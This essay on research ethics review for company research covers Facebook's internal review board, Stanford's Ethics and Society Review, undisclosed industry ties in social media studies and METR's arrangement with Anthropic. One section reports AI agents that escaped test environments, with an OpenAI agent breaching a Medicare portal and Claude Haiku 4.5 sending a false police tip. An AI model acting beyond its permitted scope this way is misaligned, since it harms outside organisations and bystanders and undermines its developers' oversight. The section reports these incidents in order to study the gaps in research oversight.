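Facebook changed its procedures in October 2014. HuffPost's *Social Media Research Ethics Clarity Needed* reported that Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study and that the researchers should have considered methods other than an experiment. The Petrie-Flom Center (2014) found the remark about methods alarming. Academics often study social media without experiments only because they lack the company's data and algorithms, and a company that can run a controlled trial would learn less without one.

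The fullest account of the new system is from 2016, when Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, set out the steps:

1. New employees learn the rules on access to data and privacy, and researchers attend further training on ethics review.
2. A researcher submits each proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics.
3. The lead can quickly approve ordinary product work, such as a test of a button's size or colour.
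4. The lead sends proposals about particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects to a group of five reviewers, and may send any other proposal as well.
5. The group weighs benefits against risks, sometimes with advice from outside experts. Research begins only when all of its members agree.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, had proposed something similar in 2013, called Consumer Subject Review Boards. Facebook's review group requires unanimity, which is stricter than the majority vote of an IRB, but the group is weaker in other respects. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* reported that all five members were Facebook employees, so the group lacked the outside member that an IRB must have. "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," said Rey Junco, who studied human-computer interaction at Iowa State University. The company also declined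 to name the members, according to the Benton Institute.

The group's criteria also favour approval. The group counts benefits to Facebook, its users and society, but the risks that Jackman mentions are to privacy, security and vulnerable populations, not to society as a whole. This is the same imbalance as in the long-range effects clause. Jackman describes how the process was supposed to work but gives no figures for how many proposals the group refused or changed, so readers cannot judge how well it worked.

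Reactions at the time were divided. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews* welcomed a longer paper on the process by Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva, and the forum's chief executive called it a "valuable model" for other researchers. Garfinkel (2017), in *Beyond IRBs*, doubted voluntary systems in general, because self-regulation seldom protects the weaker side when power is very unequal. He added that the failure of self-regulation in the 1950s and 1960s had led to the Common Rule. The history of medical research partly supports him, because the doctors who ran the hepatitis and cancer-cell experiments thought their own reasons were good enough. But a committee that can stop a study is an improvement on a researcher's private judgement, even if the company employs all its members.

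When the law doesn't require outside review, companies can also submit only some parts of their research to it, as OpenAI appears to have done in its work with MIT on emotional reliance.

### The case for leaving product tests alone

Companies have a reasonable case against reviewing everything. Jackman argues that most of Facebook's research is standard product improvement, which every industry does and which rarely raises ethical questions. The volume would also be hard to manage. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports that President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments both favoured extending the rules to private research, but that the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, particularly as most of the studies would be low in risk.

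Review could also make companies more secretive. The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's *Special Report* that singling out Facebook might drive research underground. Facebook suffered for the contagion study because it published the results. A company may change its feed for every user at once without running an experiment, and no ethics board would expect to hear about it. Requiring approval only when companies first test a change on a sample discourages them from finding out whether the change is harmful.

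These arguments work well for tests of button colours, but they do not justify using a study's purpose to decide whether it needs review, because purpose is a poor guide to risk. The contagion paper presented the experiment both as one of Facebook's regular tests of what users find engaging and as evidence for a general theory of emotion. The effect on users was the same under either description. Iphofen (2019), in *Ethical review should apply to non-academic research, too*, noticed the same problem in Britain's National Health Service, where an audit of services does not need the ethics appraisal that research does, though it may raise just as many moral questions. He attributed the difference largely to administrative convenience.

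Facebook's own system sorted proposals partly by subject, approving routine changes quickly and reviewing work on sensitive matters more closely. Subject is a better basis for sorting than purpose, and an outside body could use it too. The emotional contagion study would then get close review, but the test of 41 shades of blue would not. LinkedIn's experiments might still escape close review, since suggesting professional contacts does not sound especially personal and much of the possible harm fell on people who were not LinkedIn members.

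### AI agents and people outside the test

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, including on the internet) had affected organisations that had nothing to do with their research. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

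In July one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, describes this and other unintended actions on real websites. The company judged the overall impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

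The known harm in both cases was small, but a false lead in a murder inquiry could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. Extending the Common Rule to every company would probably not have brought such work before a board. Companies that test agents are studying software, not collecting information about living people, so the work has no human subjects in the legal sense. The Philadelphia police were closer to what SACHRP calls non-subjects, except that non-subjects are outside a study of people, and here there was no such study. The Common Rule's duty to report unexpected problems did not apply either, and the affected authorities did not hear for months.

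European regulators are approaching the problem through product law. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

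Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that a test designed to stay inside a closed environment does not become a real-world test just because the agent gets out. But that would oddly exempt tests that had failed to contain their agents. The argument is also weaker for a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police.

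## How a review of effects on society works in practice

Stanford University has reviewed research for its effects on society since 2020, two years before Kirkham's paper. The idea came from an email about a rejected grant application, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, developed a plan from the remark, as he recalls in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Satz and Bernstein set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) with Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus. The ESR covers academics' proposals rather than companies' own research, but it shows how a societal review works day to day.

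### From the statement to the money

In the review's first year, six academics in computer science, education and psychology applied for a large grant to build AI tutors and test them in schools. They applied to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a preprint by the review's founders (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), describes what happened to the proposal.

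Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. In the first part, they name the project's main risks to its target society, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. They are asked to imagine a company outside their control copying the work. The founders added the second part because early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The tutoring team, for example, wrote that its tools would help teachers do more, and would replace them only where no human teacher was available.

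HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first, and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different discipline, such as history or anthropology. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the ratings, which the researchers never see, to help decide which proposals the whole panel should discuss. The panel then either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond.

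The panel asked the tutoring team what would make the system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a substitute for them, and whether the data would come from a wide enough range of students. It also worried that software trained with rewards for keeping students engaged might do best by concentrating on those likely to stay anyway, and neglect poorer students, who have tended to drop out more often.

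The team promised to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. It put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of finding diverse students. It also promised to test the software on different groups and consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel's first comments are anonymous, and a chair then handles the correspondence to avoid conflict between colleagues. Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

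### Why control of the grant matters

Researchers take part in the review because they cannot receive funding until they do. Most AI research at Stanford is not reviewed by the university's institutional review board (IRB), because the board regards a study of an algorithm as having no human subjects. But AI researchers still need funding, which Bernstein and colleagues call "a rare moment of institutional leverage". A voluntary review would mostly attract people who already worry about ethics.

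A grant also comes early, before researchers have settled on their data and methods. One person in the trial thought the panel's comments might have changed the project, but the comments concerned data that the team had already collected.

The panel's power depends on the funder being willing to wait for its review, and extends only to that funder's money. The founders argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers who dislike it can look for money elsewhere. That also makes the review easy to avoid, and the other funder may be a company.

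Some public funders keep power over researchers for longer. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme completed an ethics checklist, and that independent experts could then screen any proposal in line for funding. The European Research Council writes the promises of researchers with ethically complex projects into their grant contracts, according to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an editorial by people involved in the Stanford review. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, Britain's Economic and Social Research Council considers suspending or ending a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the council can no longer support the project. Stanford's panel has less power once HAI has paid, although the founders planned to check on each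 project through the researchers' annual reports.

### The first-year trial

HAI sent the panel 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which are smaller sums spread over many projects. The panel asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project, though at least one member had wanted to veto several. The 100% approval rate could mean that the discussions fixed the problems or that the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone.

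The researchers and the panel tended to notice different risks. The table gives the number of seed proposals, out of 35, for which each side raised the most common risks. The panel's column counts only risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

| Risk | Raised by researchers | Added by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation in data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
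| Leaving affected people out of design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use (someone turns the work to a harmful purpose) | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found a new risk in 26 of the 35 proposals, which is good evidence that researchers overlook risks when they assess their own work. It was less helpful with solutions, proposing specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases and suggesting a possible collaborator in two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

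Many researchers also found it difficult to consider effects on people other than their participants. Several teams used the statement to discuss dangers that an IRB would handle, such as a robotic device injuring someone in the laboratory. One engineer who went through several rounds could not see how the new review differed from the old one, and thought the last round was "a little bit like busy work".

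### What the evaluation measured

The founders surveyed the lead researchers on the seed projects, and 23 of the 35 answered. All 23 were willing to submit proposals to the review again, though about three in ten would do so only if they had to. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, but a third of these chose only "somewhat agree". The 58% figure is imprecise because so few researchers answered. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version of the study published in the journal PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

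Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects gave firmer evidence, because the interviewers asked what had changed. Four researchers named a specific effect. For example, an engineering team studying wellbeing in buildings was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy, and another researcher changed how their team worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to affect their plans later, and five reported no effect.

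Nobody measured whether the review prevented any harm. The closest survey question was about public criticism, and 73% of respondents thought the review had made criticism of their project less likely. Avoiding criticism benefits the researchers, but a project can avoid it and still do harm. The founders acknowledge other limits. They had no record of what participants thought about research ethics beforehand, and a few participants had applied to HAI partly because of the review. The founders were also evaluating their own programme, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

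Whether a promise to the panel protects anyone depends on its content. A team in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to detect workers' stress without invasive devices. It recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but at first offered only to take privacy seriously. After a discussion with a chair, it agreed to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk. But an employer could build the device without those features, and the panel would have no say over it.

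### The review since 2021

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in AI funding. These latest figures come from a submission to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) by Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars from the review. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The percentages cover risks raised by either the researchers or the panel, so they are not directly comparable with the first year's counts.

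The submission contains no figures on harm prevented or promises kept, but it describes a project in which the review seems to have changed what researchers did. The researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the ESR's instructions led them to realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its use, and the panel urged them to go further. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, they concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then developed a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

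The founders' main practical worry is the number of proposals. Magnus pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Staff or junior researchers could clear the low-risk proposals first, which the founders estimated would halve the number that professors had to read. Waeiss and colleagues still saw this as a problem in 2025 and feared that a larger review could become a perfunctory checklist.

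### Attempts to extend the idea

The National Science Foundation could bring this kind of review to far more researchers than one university can. In Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed it to do something similar by including ethical, social, safety and security considerations in merit review, the process it uses to choose what to fund. In August 2024 the agency sought advice on how to do this through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*.

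Stanford HAI replied that applicants already had to describe how their work might benefit society, so NSF could ask them to describe possible harms in the same place. It suggested adding one or two reviewers to each existing panel, since this might take less time than creating a separate process. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, disagreed. Its *Washington Update* recommended a uniform process outside merit review, because NSF chooses reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field and they may not know how to judge social risks. Stanford's own practice is closer to FASEB's advice than to Stanford HAI's. A specialist panel is probably better at finding risks, but NSF would need a very large one.

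NSF does not appear to have since required applicants to describe possible harms. It postponed its next guide for applicants after an executive order called for changes to federal grant rules, according to Health Research's *Implementation of policy changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026). Since December 2025, applicants have used the 2024 guide with supplements. It is unclear whether the postponed guide would have implemented section 10343. NSF and its partners have also invested more than $18 million in ethical and societal considerations in emerging technology, but funding such work is different from checking other proposals.

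Conferences have tried asking for the same reflection after the research is finished. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to include a statement on the social consequences of their work. The next year it replaced the statement with checklist questions. The requirement applies to anyone who wants to publish there, including company employees and others who need no grant. A reviewer can ask researchers to describe a danger more honestly, but by then it is too late to collect different data or involve the people affected.

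The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted existing ethics committees to take on more of the job. It held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and interviewed eight experts. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), it made eight recommendations, including:

- Committees should ask researchers for a statement of their work's broader effects on society.
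- High-risk projects should go through review more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again before they publish.
- Committees should include people from several disciplines and people whom the research will affect.
- Company laboratories should be more open about how they review research, and work more with outsiders.

The recommendations are not binding. The institute had found that many company committees kept their decisions secret and made outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements. In 2025 Waeiss and colleagues still considered ethics committees poorly equipped to foresee the later effects of research or to deal with partnerships between universities and AI companies. They opposed expanding the role of IRBs, which were already overworked and short of resources. They preferred to make researchers responsible for the effects of their work, with coaching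 from colleagues. That may work well with academics who want to do the right thing, but coaching is less effective when a researcher's employer profits from ignoring the advice.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Two controversies in 2026 involved AI research with no human subjects. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each company's researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies told the US government about the weaknesses, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. Three days before the announcement, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), US agencies had urged a faster move to newer cryptography while assuring the public that the discoveries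 did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

On Stanford's form, the companies would have to state who relies on the affected systems, which of those users would take longest to replace them, and what the discovery would mean for other countries. In the second part, they would have to plan what to do if a test succeeded, including who could see the method, whom to warn first, and how to stop a model from repeating the attack for a customer.

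The companies have dealt with much of this by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and strengthening safeguards against new attacks. They did not say how many of these steps they had planned before the tests began. A review would have shown outsiders those plans in advance.

A review panel should not have stopped the tests. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends such testing on similar grounds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). A panel could accept this argument and focus on what happens to the results.

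Decisions about publication deserve particular attention because Anthropic has published some attacks and withheld others. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two that it released in July, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) reports that, shortly before the December announcement, the company published an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems that quantum-resistant cryptography relies on. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding some attacks and not others, and a reviewer could ask it to state them.

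A single review at the start would work poorly here, since nobody knows beforehand what a test will find. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a second review before publication would work better. The reviewers would need security clearance or something close to it, and Stanford's panel of professors was not designed to handle secrets of this kind.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by using its famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that in the same week OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

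The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that a solution used to be a sign of new understanding, which mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching to students. A company that wants the answer as proof of its model's ability has little reason to do that work. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier research. They fear that the "mass production" of true-or-false answers will damage the way mathematicians pass on ideas.

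This is a harm to a group within society, so it fits Stanford's form well. A panel would ask which mathematicians stand to lose most, and might start with students, because supervisors often choose problems to develop their students' skills. Without preventing the company from solving the problem, the panel could ask it to explain its method along with the answer, cite the work it built on, and give specialists time to study the proof before the announcement.

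More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some mathematicians rejected its reasoning. Proofs and Prompts published two replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that people can learn to interpret machine-made proofs just as they learn to interpret difficult human ones. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than answers, but pointed out that universities had rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they produced long before AI companies existed.

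A review panel would have to distinguish a loss of understanding from a loss of prestige, and mathematicians on the panel would have a personal stake in both. One more proof does almost no damage to mathematics and may do it a great deal of good, so a panel that read proposals one at a time could reasonably approve every project and still miss the combined effect of hundreds of them.

### Companies that need no grant

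Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a research grant for this work, so no outside funder could have made them wait. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could instead require the review before its researchers get something else they need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. An AI company could also require it before granting computing power. But the company would control the resource, appoint the reviewers and decide whether to follow their advice, much as Facebook did with its internal group.

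The same difficulty arises when a company funds a university project. Stanford's process works because HAI agreed to hold back its own money. A company that expects to benefit from a study has less reason to delay it or let a panel question the terms of its funding.

Even when a university does control the money, the ESR is not designed to examine a project's relationship with a company. Its form covers what the research could do to society, but not who chose the question, supplied the data or can block publication. Among the 35 proposals in the first-year trial, concerns about a collaborator came up in one researcher's statement and one set of panel comments. The founders' example is a partner whose commitment to inclusion was hard to believe because its own platform was notorious for excluding people. None of the seven common risks in the 2024 submission concerns a partner or funder.

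Kirkham's questions address the company's role. An ESR panel reviewing LinkedIn's experiments would probably have asked about jobseekers outside the network, but its form would not have prompted it to ask why no independent team could repeat the experiments.

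## Is the research independent of the company?

Kirkham first asks whether a relationship with a company puts the independence of the research at risk, but doesn't define independence. Asking who controls each stage of the work is more useful than asking only who paid for it, because a company can fund a study and leave the researchers alone, or pay nothing and still decide what they see. Research is independent of a company to the extent that people outside the company choose the question, design the study, hold and analyse the data, write up the results and decide whether to publish, and the company cannot overrule them.

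A project can be independent at some stages and not at others. The examples in the table come from several different projects.

| Stage | How a company can take control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It decides what researchers may look into | Four Meta employees reported that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather data on children using virtual-reality headsets |
| Design | It sets the measures, sample or method | A polluting manufacturer's lawyers wrote the specifications for a study of the people it had harmed |
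| Data | It extracts the data and hands them over | Nextdoor supplied the data for trials of its own filters |
| Analysis | Its staff or software produce the results | OpenAI ran its own software over the conversations in its study with MIT |
| Wording | It can edit or remove passages | Anthropic can make outside evaluators take confidential material out of their reports |
| Publication | It can refuse permission | Scientists employed by technology companies generally need approval to publish |

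The first example comes from internal documents that the employees gave to Congress, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in a 2025 paper. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta responded that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A company that keeps a topic off the research agenda may not need to control the research later, because there will be no unfavorable draft to edit.

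### Documents a reviewer would need

A reviewer could not settle these points by asking the researchers whether they felt independent. The relevant facts are mostly in documents:

- The contract or data agreement. It shows what the company must supply, who owns the results, and whether the company can end the project or cut off access halfway through.
- Approval rights, which may be in a separate non-disclosure agreement. A right to comment on a draft is much weaker than a right to remove confidential information, and that in turn is weaker than a right to stop publication. Nextdoor had the first two in a narrow form.
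- Funding history, including gifts, fellowships, travel and free computing. This shows whether a researcher's career depends on a company that did not pay for the study under review. The conflict-of-interest policy of MIT (2017) defines an aggregate figure, the total that a person receives from a single entity, which stops several small payments from looking trivial.
- Past employment, consulting and shareholdings. These show whether the researcher has former colleagues to please or money to gain.
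- The dated study plan and the drafts from before and after the company's comments. The other documents show what a company was entitled to do, and these show what it did.

A company's right to stop publication or change the conclusions should normally count as a bad answer to Kirkham's question, even if the company never uses it, because researchers who know about a veto can soften a draft before anyone asks them to. Past funding or employment is weaker evidence of a problem, since it is common and may have no connection with the study. A reviewer could often deal with it by requiring a declaration and having someone without ties to the company check the analysis.

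### Company ties in social media research

Readers of a published paper can see very little of this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they miss. The researchers collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. They searched public records for each author's links with Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn.

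They counted a link as a disclosable tie if it involved funding, employment or joint work with company employees, and fell within the period covered by the journal's rules on competing interests. That period is three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science.

| What the researchers found | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author worked for a company | 8% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
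| A reader could find a company link anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| At least one author had a disclosable tie | 49% |

Fewer than half of the papers with ties gave any sign of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Joint work was the most common kind of tie, followed by funding, while employment was fairly rare. The researchers found no clear improvement in disclosure over time.

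Half of the papers had ties to the companies, but only 21% of the authors did. A paper counts as having a tie if any of its authors has one, and authors with ties were also more prominent. Authors with three or more papers in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. An editor looking for an experienced specialist with no ties to the companies would have very few people to ask.

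Support was also concentrated among a few people. The researchers counted "company-years", each being one year of funding from or collaboration with one company. The average author had 1.27 and the highest had 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), was 0.919. Part of that inequality reflects how many authors had no recorded support.

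Some journal editors had ties too. The researchers identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had at least one disclosable tie. Editors with ties recent enough to declare handled 35% of the papers, and none of those ties appeared in the published articles. Of the papers these editors handled, 11% were by their own current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no editor without ties who had handled a paper by a current or recent co-author.

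Most peer reviewers are anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied that rate to the anonymous reviewers and estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This estimate is the least certain of their main figures, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

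Papers with ties received roughly twice as much attention as the others, measured by citations, news coverage, policy documents and similar mentions. The researchers also sorted the collection into five groups of papers that cite similar work. In three of them (mental health, social networks and political behaviour), the share with ties was about what one would expect by chance. The share was unusually high in research on the sharing of misinformation, which often used experiments on why people share false headlines, and unusually low in research on platform dynamics, the group most likely to reveal harms from the platforms' design. This pattern would suit companies that prefer the public to blame users rather than products.

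### Limits of the study

The study did not compare the findings of papers with and without company ties, so it cannot show that those ties biased any result. It also could not establish what caused the pattern in topics. Companies may have drawn researchers towards misinformation, or they may have supported people who were already studying it. Companies may also make offers to researchers because they are already prominent.

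The definition of a tie is broad. A Google grant counts as a tie for a paper about Twitter, and one paper written with a Microsoft employee counts the same as years of funding. The researchers argue that this is appropriate because findings about social media can affect every platform, and authors should also declare links with a company's competitors. But many academics would not consider a former co-author a competing interest, so some of the missing declarations may reflect disagreement about the rules rather than concealment. A reviewer using this approach should separate the kinds of tie before drawing conclusions.

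The count is also too low in one respect. When the researchers compared the editors' CVs with public records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The records would also often miss gifts, consulting, shares and board memberships. But much of the missing funding may have gone to people the study had already identified as having ties.

The results cover a small set of prestigious journals and may not hold elsewhere. The researchers chose not to release their data, saying they could not hide the identities of the people in it, so outsiders cannot recheck how particular papers were classified. The researchers also declared their own ties to companies, which are hard to avoid entirely. One was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it, and two belong to a university centre that has accepted funding and computing credits from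 Microsoft.

There are also good reasons to work with companies. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2005 which found that academics with industry funding published more and could study more novel and interesting topics. It also notes that writers on research policy tend to favour links with industry, while philosophers of science are more likely to condemn them. On some questions about social media, only a company has the data or can run the experiment, so banning all ties would leave those questions unanswered.

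### Sponsorship in drug trials

Medicine has better evidence on whether sponsorship is associated with results, because many trials address the same kind of question about similar products. In *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a systematic review in the BMJ, Lexchin and colleagues (2003) combined 18 comparisons of studies with and without drug-company sponsors. The odds of a result that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in the sponsored studies (odds ratio 4.05, 95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). If half of the unsponsored studies had favoured the sponsor's drug, about 80% of the sponsored ones would have.

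A later Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), found a smaller but still clear difference. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

Some of this difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. But the BMJ review also pointed to unsuitable comparison treatments and the failure to publish unfavourable trials. It found no evidence that the sponsored studies were of poorer quality by the usual standards, so a reviewer who checked only whether each trial was competently done would have missed the problem.

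These numbers do not apply directly to technology research, because a drug trial usually tests a product against another treatment or a placebo, while a study of misinformation may not test a product at all. Still, the medical evidence makes it harder to assume that company ties are harmless just because nobody has found misconduct.

### Industrial selection

A company can also shift a field's conclusions without influencing any researcher, by supporting those whose methods or topics already suit it. This is called industrial selection.

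Suppose that a hundred researchers study whether a product harms people, and each writes one paper a year. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds harm 20% of the time. They publish 30 + 10 = 40 papers that find harm, out of 100. The company then funds the second group, which doubles its output. There are now 30 + 20 = 50 papers that find harm, out of 150. The share has fallen from 40% to 33%, even though no one has changed a result or become less honest.

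The effect can grow if the field rewards productive researchers. For example, if universities later refilled all hundred posts, choosing people from each group in proportion to its number of papers, the second group would hold two thirds of the posts.

| Situation | Papers from first group | Papers from second group | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| Company money doubles the second group's output | 50 | 100 | 33% |
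| Universities refill the posts, and the money continues | 33 | 133 | 28% |
| Universities refill the posts, and the money stops | 33 | 67 | 33% |

After the money stops, the share does not return to 40%, because the people the company supported now have the jobs.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that company money can bias a whole scientific community without corrupting any individual in it. It is enough that researchers use different methods and that the community rewards success, both of which are ordinary features of science.

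Either group in the example could be right. If the product is mostly harmless and the first method gives many false alarms, the company's money has made the literature more accurate. But the company still chose between the methods according to its own interests, and that should worry a reviewer even if it happened to favour the better one. A reviewer could not detect this by looking at one study at a time, because every contract in the example could guarantee complete freedom. The reviewer would need to know whom else the company had funded and, ideally, whom it had turned down.

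The findings on social media research are consistent with industrial selection. A small group received most of the support, its members were unusually prominent, and papers with industry ties clustered in a topic that focuses on users. But the study cannot distinguish selection from the other explanations.

Counting grants and jobs also misses researchers who depend on a company's tools. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. Forty-four had an author from industry, but 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. An academic who uses one might truthfully declare no ties to a company and still be unable to do the work without its product. The researchers caution that such reliance does not prove that companies have captured the field, and their sample predates today's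 much larger commercial models.

### METR and its place inside Anthropic

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. Much of METR's work depends on AI companies giving it access, so METR is a good test of the definition by stages.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had been at Anthropic since 12 August and stayed until 29 October, together doing the work of about two and a half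 full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data.

METR's funding is fairly independent of AI companies. It comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. METR has not taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

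METR's control over its reports has varied. In a pilot in early 2026, four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that no company could block the public report, but each could withdraw without the public being told. Anthropic had much more power over a review that METR published in October, before the new terms applied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

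Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers about these redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

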